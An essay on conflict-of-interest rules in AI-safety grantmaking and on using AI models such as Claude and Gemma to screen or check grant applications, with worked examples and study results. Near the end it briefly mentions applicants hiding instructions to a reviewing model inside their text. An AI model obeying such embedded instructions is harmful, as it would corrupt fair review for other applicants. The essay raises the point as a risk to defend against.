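Money can also pass between reviewers and applicants as loans, consulting fees or gifts. Coefficient Giving asks staff to refuse gifts when they politely can, and to disclose any accepted gift worth more than $50. Funders also need rules for romantic relationships and shared housing, since many reviewers and applicants belong to the same social circle. Friendship is harder to define. One draft policy counted people as close friends if they spent about four hours a month together, alone or in a small group.

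Conflicts of interest caused by rivalry are easy to overlook because people usually worry about favouritism. A reviewer whose own organisation raises money from the same donors as the applicant benefits slightly when a competitor fails. A reviewer who has argued with the applicant online for years may also enjoy rejecting the application.

Donors can also have conflicts. If a donor owns shares in an AI company and funds a group that campaigns for strict limits on such companies, the group's success could make those shares less valuable. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz also invested. Holden Karnofsky, who helped found Open Philanthropy and led it for years, is married to Anthropic's president. He once said their equity gave him about as strong a conflict of interest regarding the company as anyone could have.

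Nobody can make a donor withdraw from decisions about his own money. Coefficient Giving forbids its staff to trade shares on a restricted list, but the policy doesn't cover the donors they advise. A donor can disclose his holdings and leave the decision to reviewers who own no AI shares. Holdings alone don't determine whether a decision is biased, though. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes Tallinn's money, recommended a grant to Green-Lowe's lobbying group.

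### The Long-Term Future Fund's changing rules

In 2019 the fund's members voted in a shared spreadsheet. Members with a possible conflict described it in a comment in the applicant's row, and could also comment if they suspected a colleague had one. The others decided whether the member in question should withdraw from voting. Up to that point they had always agreed with the member's own view on whether to withdraw, either because members judged their own conflicts well or because nobody wanted to overrule a colleague.

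Members flagged past work, shared housing, long friendships, romantic relationships and personal quarrels with applicants. When a grant rested mainly on the support of a member who lived with the applicant, the others usually looked for outside opinions. If the vote of a member with a conflict affected the result, the fund described the tie in its public write-up, and sometimes a second member with a weaker tie added a separate assessment. One member recommended a researcher with whom he had founded a software company. He disclosed this in the write-up and said that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would judge the quality of the work.

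The fund put a more detailed draft online in 2020, as *Request for Feedback*. Its main idea was that reviewers should keep voting in most cases, but that the fund should tell the public about the tie. By 2022, EA Funds was using working rules that made nearly the opposite choice:

| Reviewer's tie to the applicant | 2020 draft | EA Funds' rules by 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Current partner | Withdraws | Withdraws by default |
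| Housemate | May vote, but the fund publishes the tie | Withdraws by default |
| Close friend | May vote after disclosing the tie | Withdraws by default |
| Ordinary friend | Need not disclose it | Depends on the risk of bias |
| Public disclosure | Expected when a tied reviewer votes | Optional |

Under the later rules, a reviewer with a conflict of interest had to tell the fund's chair, but didn't have to say whether the relationship with the applicant was friendly or romantic. The reviewer gave up access to the evaluation document so that colleagues could write frankly, but could still answer their questions as an informal referee. If nobody else could assess the application, EA Funds would try to pass it to another good funder. If that failed, EA Funds preferred an evaluation by the conflicted reviewer to no evaluation, after its head and the fund's chair had discussed the case.

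In practice, the head of EA Funds often suggested that a reviewer with a conflict join the discussion but not vote. One manager at first withdrew over even small conflicts, but later would always withdraw over a romantic relationship, very probably over a shared home or employer, and probably over a close friendship. EA Funds planned to publish a polished policy but was short of staff.

### What other funders do

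Reviewers in a 2021 round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund declared their conflicts of interest after reading the list of applicants, then voted as a group on those conflicts at their first meeting. A reviewer with a conflict could answer questions about the applicant but otherwise stayed out of the discussion, and could not give the applicant any money. Mowshowitz reports that by 2026 the only change to the core process was an added preliminary round, so these rules probably still apply.

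A reviewer's recusal does limited harm to an applicant's chances under the S-process, because one other enthusiastic reviewer is enough to secure funding. But it may matter when there are few reviewers. If Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares withdrew from judging their own institute in 2025, as the 2021 rules would have required, only four of the six Main Track reviewers could have funded it.

A reviewer in the 2021 round listed what an organisation should do if it only wanted more money, including associating with insiders without creating a clear conflict of interest. The conflict-of-interest rule stops an applicant's business partner from funding her, but it also gives her a reason to befriend several reviewers without becoming close to any of them.

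At Coefficient Giving, everyone who investigates grants keeps a list of relatives, partners, close friends, past employers, mentors and financial interests that might overlap with their work, and updates it at least once a year. The legal team reviews the list and recommends how to handle each one. The mildest step is to disclose the tie to the people who approve the grant. The team can also require an independent reviewer or make the investigator withdraw, depending on how strong the tie is and who else could do the work. Failing to disclose a tie can count as poor performance, but staff are never penalized for disclosing too much.

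This approach gives the decision to someone outside the reviewer's circle, which the Long-Term Future Fund's spreadsheet did not do. The public can't check how well it works, because Open Philanthropy, as the organisation was then called, stopped publishing its staff's relationships with grantees by default in August 2017. A commenter on the 2020 draft argued that such secrecy is more acceptable for an organisation that advises a few donors, who can ask for the details, than for a fund that collects money from the public.

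Manifund relies on public disclosure to manage conflicts of interest. *Announcing Manifund Regrants* describes how it gives budgets to individuals called regrantors, who choose grants alone and explain each one in writing. Manifund publishes the regrantor's name, the recipient, the amount and the explanation. Anyone who knows that the regrantor and recipient are friends can then say so, but other readers may not be able to tell. Several of Manifund's 2025 regrantors had received Manifund grants themselves, so applicants may later become reviewers.

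The launch announcement for Lightcone Commons contains no rule on conflicts of interest. A donor who objects to a reviewer's conflict can stop following that reviewer but can't prevent others from following them.

### One conflicted score out of five

Suppose a fund approves applications with an average above 2.5 on a scale from −5 to +5. Four reviewers average 2.2. The fifth, a close friend of the applicant, gives a 5:

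(4 × 2.2 + 5) ÷ 5 = 2.76

The grant passes, although it would have failed on the other four scores. Any score above 3.7 from the friend would have been enough, so he wouldn't even have needed to give the maximum. The fund could respond in several ways:

| What the fund does | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Discloses the tie and counts the score | 2.76 | Approved |
| Counts the score at half weight | 2.51 | Approved |
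| Leaves out the score | 2.20 | Rejected |
| Leaves out the score, but the friend persuades two colleagues to add a point each | 2.70 | Approved |

During the debate over the 2020 draft, the fund's managers considered reducing the weight of votes cast by people with a conflict of interest, but half a vote could still decide the outcome at this fund.

In the last row, the friend has withdrawn from scoring but not from the discussion. In the Harvard experiment on invented scores, nearly half of the reviewers changed their scores after seeing other people's, so he could plausibly persuade two colleagues to change theirs by a point. They may also want to please him even if he says nothing. In *Nepotism and Sexism in Peer-Review* (1997), Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold studied fellowship applications at the Swedish Medical Research Council, which didn't let reviewers score applicants they were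 associated with. Applicants with a tie to a committee member still got better scores from the other members than their publications would have predicted. Those applicants may have been better in ways that publication counts miss, but the result suggests that a reviewer who doesn't score an application can still influence its score.

If a reviewer who is friends with an applicant is recused from the discussion, his colleagues can talk freely, but they lose what he knows about her. A fund can recover most of that knowledge by asking him to answer factual questions in writing before the discussion and telling the other reviewers about the friendship. For example, he might report that she finished her last project late but did it well, without saying whether she deserves the grant.

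When a reviewer only discloses a conflict of interest, colleagues have to work out how much to discount his opinion, and people seem to be bad at this. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested it in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Volunteers guessed the value of coins in a jar from a distance, with advice from people who had examined the jar closely but earned more when the guess was too high. When the advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more. The volunteers discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so their guesses got worse.

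Strangers advising each other about coins are in a very different position from colleagues who will work together again next month. Later research by Sunita Sah and Loewenstein found that disclosure can help when advisers are free to avoid the conflict, because they prefer to have nothing to disclose. A reviewer who must disclose that he is scoring his housemate may well let someone else do it, in which case disclosure is useful mainly because it encourages recusal.

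### When the best-informed reviewer has a tie

The strongest objection to recusal in the 2020 debate was that the members best able to judge a grant were also the most likely to have ties to the applicants. Usually only one or two members of the Long-Term Future Fund understood a project and its applicants well enough to judge them, and the whole group couldn't spend more than about an hour on each grant. If the knowledgeable member withdrew, the others could reject a good project or take that member's word for it. Taking the member's word would mean voting based on trust in a colleague, and the fund would look more independent without being so.

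The fund's manager also worried that strict rules would punish applicants for working with reviewers, and reviewers for helping projects they admired. Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy* similarly warns that ruling out applicants with personal connections would mean losing some of the funder's best opportunities.

Critics of the draft replied that the other reviewers could still ask the recused member for information, and would have to investigate more carefully themselves. One thought the fund should have someone else research the application. Another pointed out that a recused Supreme Court judge takes no part in the debate, so a member who still influences the decision isn't really recused. The disagreement was partly about reviewers' time, since a fund with full-time staff can hand an application to someone else more easily than one whose reviewers have an afternoon a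 week.

Danielle Li measured both sides of this dilemma in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), using about 100,000 NIH applications. She counted how many members of each panel had cited the applicant's earlier work, a sign that they worked in the same area. Permanent panel members have more influence than temporary ones, so Li could compare applicants who had the same number of these reviewers but different numbers of permanent members among them. To judge the quality of rejected applications, she looked for papers on the same topic that the applicants published soon afterwards.

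Applicants did better when reviewers in their own area had more influence, even after Li controlled for the quality of their work. But those reviewers were also better at telling good applications in that area from bad ones. She estimated that the benefit of their knowledge slightly outweighed the harm of their bias, and that removing their influence would have reduced the quality of the research NIH funded by 2–3%.

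A simple calculation shows how that can happen. Suppose a reviewer with no tie makes errors with a standard deviation of 2 points but no bias. A reviewer with a tie scores everyone she knows 1 point too high, but her other errors have a standard deviation of only 1. The average squared error is the bias squared plus the standard deviation squared:

no tie: 0² + 2² = 4

tie: 1² + 1² = 2

The reviewer with the conflict of interest is more accurate despite her bias. If her bias rose to 2 points, her average squared error would be 5, and the fund would do better without her.

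Li's results support letting specialists judge work in their own specialty, but they are much weaker evidence about letting reviewers judge friends and partners. NIH already barred reviewers from judging close collaborators and people at their own institutions, so the ties she measured were mostly intellectual. Reviewers who work on the same problem as an applicant learn a lot about the applicant's research. They learn more about it than reviewers who live with the applicant, and are probably less biased.

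Average accuracy also doesn't show which applicants are harmed by mistakes. If a reviewer with ties to applicants adds a point to everyone she knows, strangers lose grants to her acquaintances, even if the fund's choices improve overall. A fund can reduce this problem by using her knowledge but not her score. STScI's *Conflicts of Interest* aims for Hubble telescope reviewers to have no stake in the result and for the people discussing a proposal to know enough to assess the science.

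### A reviewer whose former students apply

Suppose Dana runs a three-month training programme in AI safety and also reviews for a small fund. Twelve of the fund's 60 applicants this round are her graduates. She watched each of them work every week, so she knows far more about them than another reviewer could learn on a video call. But her programme raises money partly by showing that its graduates find work in the field, so every grant to one of them helps her next funding application.

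Ryan Kidd, who helps lead MATS, has been a Manifund regrantor. MATS is now so large that excluding everyone connected with it would rule out many experienced reviewers, and a growing share of applicants would have some tie to it.

Suppose a reviewer, Dana, taught 12 of the 60 applicants in a funding round. If she scores all 60, she can favour her graduates. If she withdraws from scoring only those 12, she can still help them by giving low scores to the other 48, who are competing for the same money. She may do this without noticing if she has come to think that people trained elsewhere lack some skill she teaches. It is safest for her not to score anyone in a round with so many of her graduates, but the fund might not have another reviewer with her experience.

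The fund could instead ask Dana to rank her 12 graduates against one another. Her programme benefits when more of its graduates get grants, but it matters less to her which ones do, so a ranking gives the fund most of what she knows without letting her raise the whole group's scores. She may still have a favourite among the 12, so she should also disclose friendships with any of them. Someone else then compares a few of the graduates with outside applicants to decide how many deserve money.

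When there is only one graduate, Dana has nobody to rank them against. She can instead answer the questions the fund asks every referee, such as whether the applicant finished the project and whether she would take them again. The fund should treat her as a well-informed referee and count only the other reviewers' scores.

### Reviewers paid a share of the money

At Lightcone Commons, a reviewer who directs $1 million earns $20,000 from the 2% fee. The platform expects new reviewers to spend at least 40 to 50 hours getting started and another 20 to 30 hours on each round, so a reviewer who worked the minimum would earn about $250 to $330 an hour in the first round. This pay may attract people who would otherwise be too busy.

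The reviewer is paid the same fee whichever project gets the money, so the fee gives her no reason to favour a friend. She would also keep the fee if she withdrew from a friend's application, because the money would go to the next project on her list. A recusal rule would be easy to add.

A reviewer who earns 2% of the money donors grant on her advice has a conflict of interest over how much they give in total. Suppose she believes that only $500,000 worth of the projects she has seen deserve funding and that donors should save the rest of their money. She earns $10,000 if she persuades them of this, but $20,000 if she lets them think the next $500,000 would be nearly as well spent. Paying her the same 2% on money she advises donors to save, as with the Survival and Flourishing Fund's "hold" option, would remove most of the temptation. A fixed fee per round would too, although a reviewer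 whose advice nobody followed would earn just as much.

Mowshowitz has noticed that a task meant to take 30 hours may involve allocating as much money as the reviewer will earn in a lifetime. He deals with this by reminding himself that donors trust him because he spends most of his time trying to understand things. That may work for him, but donors can't observe it and have to judge from his recommendations.

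When the Long-Term Future Fund closed, it planned to distribute $2 million through Lightcone Commons, a platform that Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, had just started. The platform's 3% fee created a conflict of interest. Together with a 2% fee for reviewers, it would have cost the fund about $100,000. EA Funds says that Lightcone waived both fees on this money to avoid any appearance of a conflict. A commenter welcomed the waiver but thought the choice of recipients mattered more, since in such a small field many of them would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing. He considered this inevitable, and acceptable as long as everyone recognised it.

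### When applicants score one another

Hubble's rules treat involvement in a closely competing proposal as a conflict. In distributed peer review, applicants score one another's applications, so every reviewer is a competitor. Funders accept this because it gives them many reviewers who already know the subject of the call.

The UK uses distributed peer review to allocate time on the AI Research Resource, its public computing system for AI research. According to the *Distributed peer review applicant and reviewer guidance*, which the government updated in June 2026, each applicant reviews up to five other applications and rates them from one to five stars. Reviewers have three to four weeks, and anyone who misses the deadline has their own application rejected automatically. The same happens to applicants who consistently give poor scores without good reasons.

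The threat of rejection should discourage crude cheating, but an applicant reviewing rivals can still take one star off each score and cite a real weakness to justify it. If each application gets five reviews, losing one star lowers its average by 0.2, which may be enough to change the outcome near the cutoff. The guidance lets reviewers declare conflicts but mentions no way to stop them from scoring direct competitors.

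UKRI, the UK's national research funder, has stronger protection against conflicts of interest in its 2026 call for work on explainable AI, which aims to make AI systems' decisions understandable to people. Under the rules in UKRI's *Distributed Peer Review*, each team nominates up to two reviewers and receives around eight applications to score from 1 to 6. UKRI divides the applications into two pools and ranks each pool separately. Reviewers score only applications from the pool that doesn't include their own.

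Suppose seven reviewers give a rival's application a 5, and the eighth, who is also an applicant, gives it a 1. The average falls from 5 to 4.5. In a single ranking, that could move the eighth reviewer's application ahead of the rival's. With two pools, the low score affects only the ranking in the pool where the reviewer isn't competing.

UKRI never lets two applicants review each other, because they could agree to exchange praise. Colluding would then take at least four teams, each scoring the next favourably. Reviewers also never see applications from their own institution, and applicants don't learn who reviewed them. Moderators look for widely differing scores and for reviewers who mark everyone down without explanation, and they can recommend excluding those reviews.

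These rules leave a small gap because, after ranking the pools, UKRI may spread the grants across research areas and avoid paying for duplicates. An applicant could therefore benefit if a project on her own topic did badly in the other pool. The pools also don't prevent favouritism, since reviewers can see applicants' names and have to declare friendships themselves.

UKRI says that having applicants review one another has produced positive results at the European Southern Observatory and the Volkswagen Foundation, but gives no figures. In the observatory's experiment, astronomers who had applied for telescope time reviewed one another's proposals. Wolfgang Kerzendorf, Ferdinando Patat and colleagues (2020) found the results statistically similar to those of an ordinary panel. But the astronomers were volunteers, and they had nothing to gain by marking down a rival because the experiment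 did not decide who got telescope time.

In *Peer Review and Competition in the Art Exhibition Game* (2016), Stefano Balietti and colleagues paid volunteers to create pictures and review one another's. When the volunteers competed for the rewards, they gave more unfair reviews and agreed with each other less. This shows why a funder needs safeguards, but not whether UKRI's work. UKRI's Metascience Unit plans to evaluate the process. It could test the pools by asking some applicants to score a few rivals from their own pool and checking whether they gave lower scores than other reviewers gave the same applications. The applicants' scores wouldn't count, but they would have to believe that they did, so UKRI would need to explain the test to them afterwards.

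Michael Merrifield and Donald Saari suggested another safeguard in *Telescope Time Without Tears* (2009). Applicants rank one another's proposals, and those whose rankings are close to the group's get a small boost to their own proposals. An applicant who unfairly ranks a strong rival last hurts her own chances, but so does one who correctly sees promise that everyone else has missed, so the boost is a poor choice for a fund looking for outliers.

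A small AI safety fund could save its own reviewers a lot of time with distributed review, in which applicants review each other's proposals. If 100 applicants each reviewed five proposals, the fund would have 500 reviews. But many applicants are newcomers, and some proposals contain ideas that applicants wouldn't want competitors to read. Excluding reviewers from the same institution would also miss many of the ties in this field, since two independent researchers may share a house but have no institution. The fund would have to ask applicants about those ties directly. It could use applicants' scores for the first screening and have its own reviewers make the final choice.

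## AI models as reviewers

Applicants who review one another save a fund time, but they are competing for the same money. An AI model can save more time and isn't applying for a grant. Funders have more reason to want this help as applications increase. The Research on Research Institute's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* reports that applications have grown by 14% for the British Academy's postdoctoral fellowships and by 142% for the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships. The increases it describes began soon after ChatGPT launched.

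A funder can use a model to screen out the weakest applications before anyone reads them, to act as one more reviewer, or to check a person's verdict. The harm from a mistake depends on the role. Suppose a model underrates our physicist. If it is screening, nobody reads her application or learns of the mistake. If it is one of four reviewers, it lowers her average score. If it is checking a verdict, someone who has already read her application sees the model's reasons and can reject them.

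### The Corrigibility Research Fund's 2026 round

Max Harms used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, as a check. He had between $50,000 and $150,000 to give away and requests totaling more than $2.4 million. He first read all of the more than 100 applications himself and privately rated each as not promising (about 75%), promising (15%) or very promising (10%).

After turning away some obvious scams and hopeless cases, he gave 93 of the applications to Claude Opus 5, each in a separate session. Claude's instructions were to put the application in one of the same three bands, research the applicant and point out any red flags. Each session also included an early draft of Harms's account of how he judges applications.

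Harms and Claude chose the same band in 73% of cases. In another 6%, they differed only on how promising the applicant was, and Harms moved on after reading Claude's explanation. In the remaining 21%, one rated the applicant promising and the other did not, so Harms read Claude's reasons closely. If he decided Claude had missed something important, he added notes to the instructions and ran the application again with another model, Fable 5.

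| Who first rated the applicant promising | Share of applications | Harms accepted Claude's verdict | Harms kept his own verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only Harms | 11% | 9% | 2% |
| Only Claude | 9% | 4% | 5% |

(The rows add up to 20% instead of 21% because of rounding.)

Harms warned that the 73% agreement is less impressive than it looks. He had judged about three-quarters of the applications not promising, so a rule that rejected every application would have matched him slightly more often than Claude did.

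Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that corrects for this problem. It is 0 when two reviewers agree no more often than chance would produce, and 1 when they always agree. On the simpler question of whether an applicant was promising at all, Harms and Claude agreed about 79% of the time. Harms rated about 25% of applicants promising, and the table implies that Claude rated about 23% promising (25 − 11 + 9). Therefore:

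agreement expected by chance = 0.25 × 0.23 + 0.75 × 0.77 ≈ 0.64

kappa = (0.79 − 0.64) ÷ (1 − 0.64) ≈ 0.4

The inputs are approximate, because Harms rounded his percentages and his 25% includes applications Claude never assessed. Kappa is close to an ordinary correlation for two yes-or-no verdicts like these, so Claude seems to have agreed with Harms more than British research reviewers agree with each other (0.24). But Harms's pool contained many applications that almost anyone would reject, which makes agreement easier.

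Claude's verdicts were also not fully independent. Besides having Harms's methods, Claude could see some of his emails, because he had exported the applications from his inbox. In most of his replies, Harms said only that he would keep the application in mind, but some revealed a little of his opinion.

Harms wanted the exercise to make him pay attention and give people second chances. About four applicants got one, but about eight he had first liked lost their place on his list. We don't know whether those changes improved his choices. Claude may have noticed real weaknesses, or Harms may have been swayed by a well-written argument. He could find out by asking Claude to argue against his verdict on a few applications, whatever its own assessment. If he changed his mind just as often, he would know that he was responding to the writing.

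The round also suggests that Claude is good at checking applicants' claims about their code. It sometimes downloaded and ran an applicant's code, which few part-time reviewers would do, and gave credit when the code passed as many tests as the applicant had said. But Harms was more worried about people who only pretended to care about corrigibility. Two academics sent applications that read like AI writing and cited his work in ways he found superficial. Claude still rated both promising after he pushed it to be less charitable, and he overruled it.

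The checking took about 13 hours, or eight minutes per application, and Harms did other work during much of that time. If Claude had done the screening instead, he would have saved his reading time but lost 11 of every 25 applicants he had first liked. He had not rated any of those applicants very promising.

### What a model is worth as an extra reviewer

Thelwall, Yusuf and colleagues tested six open-weight models (ones that anyone can download and run) on British research applications. The best of them, Google's Gemma 3 27B, agreed with individual reviewers slightly less than the reviewers agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.19 against 0.24). Given two applications, it would pick the reviewers' preferred one between 57% and 61% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

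These figures allow a rough estimate of how much the model would add to a small panel. Take the average score from an enormous panel of reviewers as the right answer. One reviewer's scores would then have a correlation of √0.24 ≈ 0.49 with the right answer, and Gemma's would have a correlation of 0.19 ÷ 0.49 ≈ 0.39. If the model and the people make unrelated mistakes, averaging their standardised scores gives:

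| Who scores each application | Correlation with the enormous panel |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.62 |
| Two people and the model | 0.66 |
| Three people | 0.70 |

Gemma would add about half as much as a third human reviewer, at almost no cost. But a fund would have to standardise the scores first, because Gemma's had a standard deviation of about 0.3 points on a six-point scale, while the human reviewers' had one of more than 0.8. In a plain average, Gemma would have little more than a third of a person's influence.

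Gemma did worse on the shortlisted applications, where its ranking correlated at only 0.17 with the final panel's average scores. Its input contained only the sections on the project's aims and methods, with nothing written specifically about the team. Leaving out the team would matter even more at an AI safety fund, where reviewers often care most about the applicant.

Giving a model more of an application doesn't necessarily bring its scores closer to those of experts. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026) tested models on the Swedish fellowship applications in which Wennerås and Wold had found favouritism. The best correlation with the experts' scores was 0.33, about half the correlation between reviewers, and it came from a model given only titles and summaries. When the same model was given the full text, the correlation was 0.24.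 There were only 142 applications, so the difference could be due to chance.

### Which faults models notice

In *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, Thorne, James and colleagues (2026) deliberately added faults to good grant applications to see which ones a model would miss. They used six real computer science proposals from one British university and 42 kinds of fault, such as an inflated budget or a missing team member. A small open-weight model, GPT-OSS-20B, reviewed each altered version. Three other models judged whether the review criticised the fault, and their judgements agreed well with those of a person who checked 50 cases.

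| Kind of fault | Share fully caught |
|---|---|
| Poor fit with the funding call | 41% |
| Budget | 29% |
| Timeline | 21% |
| Expected impact | 14% |
| Team's competence | 8% |
| Clarity | 6% |

The model never flagged the problem when the researchers removed the explanations of acronyms. Thorne and colleagues think it infers missing information from context instead of flagging the gap, so a vague plan can look complete. The high figure for fit with the call may also overstate the model's ability, because the researchers planted those faults in the call document, where an odd requirement probably stands out more.

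Reviewing a proposal section by section caught 29% of the faults, compared with 17% for reading it all at once. Having the model play five different experts, such as a cost analyst and a sceptic about methods, and then combine their reviews also caught 17%, but used far more computing. Five personas built on one model apparently miss most of the same faults. Knowledge Media Institute's *SKM nets UKRI grant to put AI in the grant-review driving seat* describes a project of about £200,000 that is testing a similar idea, in which specialist AI agents each score one criterion.

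The model was also not very consistent. When it scored the same version of a proposal repeatedly, its scores had a standard deviation of about 0.9 points on a six-point scale, or 0.7 when it worked section by section. A fund that uses a single score is therefore relying partly on chance. Thelwall and colleagues reduced this problem by averaging up to ten scores for each application, with slightly different instructions each time.

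The models in both studies are much weaker than the best ones available in late 2026, including those that Harms used, so the results are better read as a minimum than as a limit on what AI can do. Both teams needed models that could run on isolated computers, because grant applications are confidential. For the same reason, the *Distributed peer review applicant and reviewer guidance* for Britain's public AI computing system forbids reviewers to give application documents to any AI model. Grantmaking.ai publishes most of each application, so it could test the strongest models on its past rounds.

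Human reviewers disagree with each other a lot, so even a perfect model would often disagree with them. A fund couldn't tell whether the model or the reviewers were right without some measure of how the projects turned out.

### A call that used AI to reject half its applicants

CRANE is a British cybersecurity research network led by the University of Oxford. It has £6 million from UKRI's engineering council, according to Greenberg in *UKRI Launches Cybersecurity Network to Improve UK Resiliency*. In June 2026 it invited proposals for short projects, offering up to £50,000 each from a total of about £580,000. CRANE (2026) told applicants that it might use AI tools in "initial assessment", that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews, and that an award panel would make the final ranking decisions.

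In September, Times Higher Education reported that AI had rejected half of the proposals for a UKRI-funded call before any person saw them (*AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm*, 2026). Academics protested, and UKRI faced criticism for supporting the network, CRANE. By 5 October, CRANE had promised to review every application again (Times Higher Education, *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed*, 2026).

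Applicants could reasonably have expected an accountable reviewer, and no reviewer can be accountable for a review that no person wrote. Those who wanted the full £50,000 could write up to 4,000 words and needed their institution's written agreement. CRANE could still argue that it had warned everyone, since an initial assessment can end in rejection. It had planned to announce results by 11 September, so repeating the review probably took it more time than the AI had saved.

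A screening tool also needs to be very accurate to reject half of the applications without losing many strong ones. Suppose a tool's scores have a correlation of 0.26 with the reviewers' average, as Gemma's did, and that both follow a bell curve. If the tool rejects the lowest-scoring tenth, it removes about 4% of the applications that reviewers would have placed in their top tenth. If it rejects the lower half, it removes about 32% of them. CRANE's tool may have been more or less accurate than that, but any imperfect tool rejects far more strong applications when it rejects a larger share of the pool.

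The "la Caixa" Foundation in Barcelona screens biomedical proposals with an algorithm that suggests removals to a human overseer, as Carbonell Cortés et al. describe. *When AI rejects your grant proposal* reports that in one round the system flagged 122 of 714 proposals as having little chance of winning a grant. Two people read those 122 and put 46 back, so the foundation rejected 76, or about 11%. It would be most useful to know how many of the 46 went on to win a grant. The two readers knew that the system had flagged every proposal they saw, which may have made them harsher.

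The foundation trained its system on past successful applications, so the system may learn old preferences as well as signs of quality. *AI exposes what grant review really measures* (Trattner and LaRosa, 2026) cites a Dutch study of young researchers whose review scores fell close to a funding threshold. Over the next eight years, those just above the threshold received more than twice as much further funding as those just below it. A model trained on past winners would treat some of this luck as merit. AI safety funds would have the same problem, and far fewer past grants to train on.

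UKRI's own plans are slower. It wants to halve the time it takes to process grants by 2031, but it will begin its work on AI assessment with a trial on past applications, comparing what AI would have concluded with the decisions people made. Meanwhile, it is testing initial screening by its staff. The trial is a sensible first step because it can't harm any applicant, but a model could do well in it by repeating the reviewers' mistakes.

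### Shared errors, flattery and the claim to a human reader

Speed is the best argument for AI review. A model can also treat applications more consistently than a tired person. Harms used a new session for each application, so Claude's standards could not drift between the first and the last. Schipper suspected that his own standards had drifted when he judged eight reports in a row.

A model that treats applications consistently also repeats its mistakes. If several funds use the same model with similar instructions, a good application that it underrates could be rejected by all of them. AI safety has few funders, and a researcher rejected by all of them may leave the field. Funds could lower this risk by using different models, or by agreeing to have people read some of the applications rejected by each other's models.

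Applicants can also learn to write for the model. They get one attempt per round to impress a human reviewer, but they can ask an AI model to score a draft and revise it 50 times before submitting. Harms published his methods and the prompt he gave Claude, so applicants to his second round could run nearly the same check on their own drafts. Some would use the scores to improve their projects, while others would only learn which phrases raise the score. An applicant could also hide instructions to the model in the text. Harms found no sign of such tricks in his first round, and they would have done little to help an applicant because he made every decision himself.

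Geraint Rees of University College London has warned that new AI agents could add to the flood of applications and make the best ideas harder to find, according to Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded* (2026). If reviewers use the same agents, the model is partly judging its own writing and may miss what Harms noticed in the two academics' applications.

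AI safety has an additional problem, because the companies that make the best models have a stake in some of the grants. Thelwall and colleagues warn that companies' political priorities can influence the models they make. A fund that asked Claude whether to support a campaign for strict limits on Anthropic would be relying on a model made by the campaign's target. Asking models from two rival companies would help reveal a bias in one of them, but not a shared bias in favour of the whole industry.

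Applicants might doubt that they were treated fairly even if the model reviewing their proposals was accurate. They have spent days on a proposal, and many think a person should read it and be accountable for the decision. Funders that rely on the same community for reviewers can't ignore this. Times Higher Education's *REF ‘not the place’ to experiment with AI assessment* (2026) reports that an official at Research England, which is part of UKRI, expects "social acceptability" to be a large challenge for AI tools in the next national assessment of university research.

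Human review can be cursory. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round allowed for about nine minutes per application, and reviewers at Lightcone Commons may ignore most of the applications they receive. An applicant might prefer a careful AI assessment that a person then checks to a quick look from someone with 200 more applications to read. The applicant's claim to human review is strongest where the model alone would reject the proposal, because otherwise no person would read it.

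A fund could meet that claim by having someone read every application its model marks for rejection, as the "la Caixa" Foundation does. If there are too many to read, the fund could tell applicants in advance that a model may reject them, let them ask for a human reading, and have people read a random sample of the rejections. The sample can't be tiny, because if a reviewer read 20 rejected applications and found no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as 14%.
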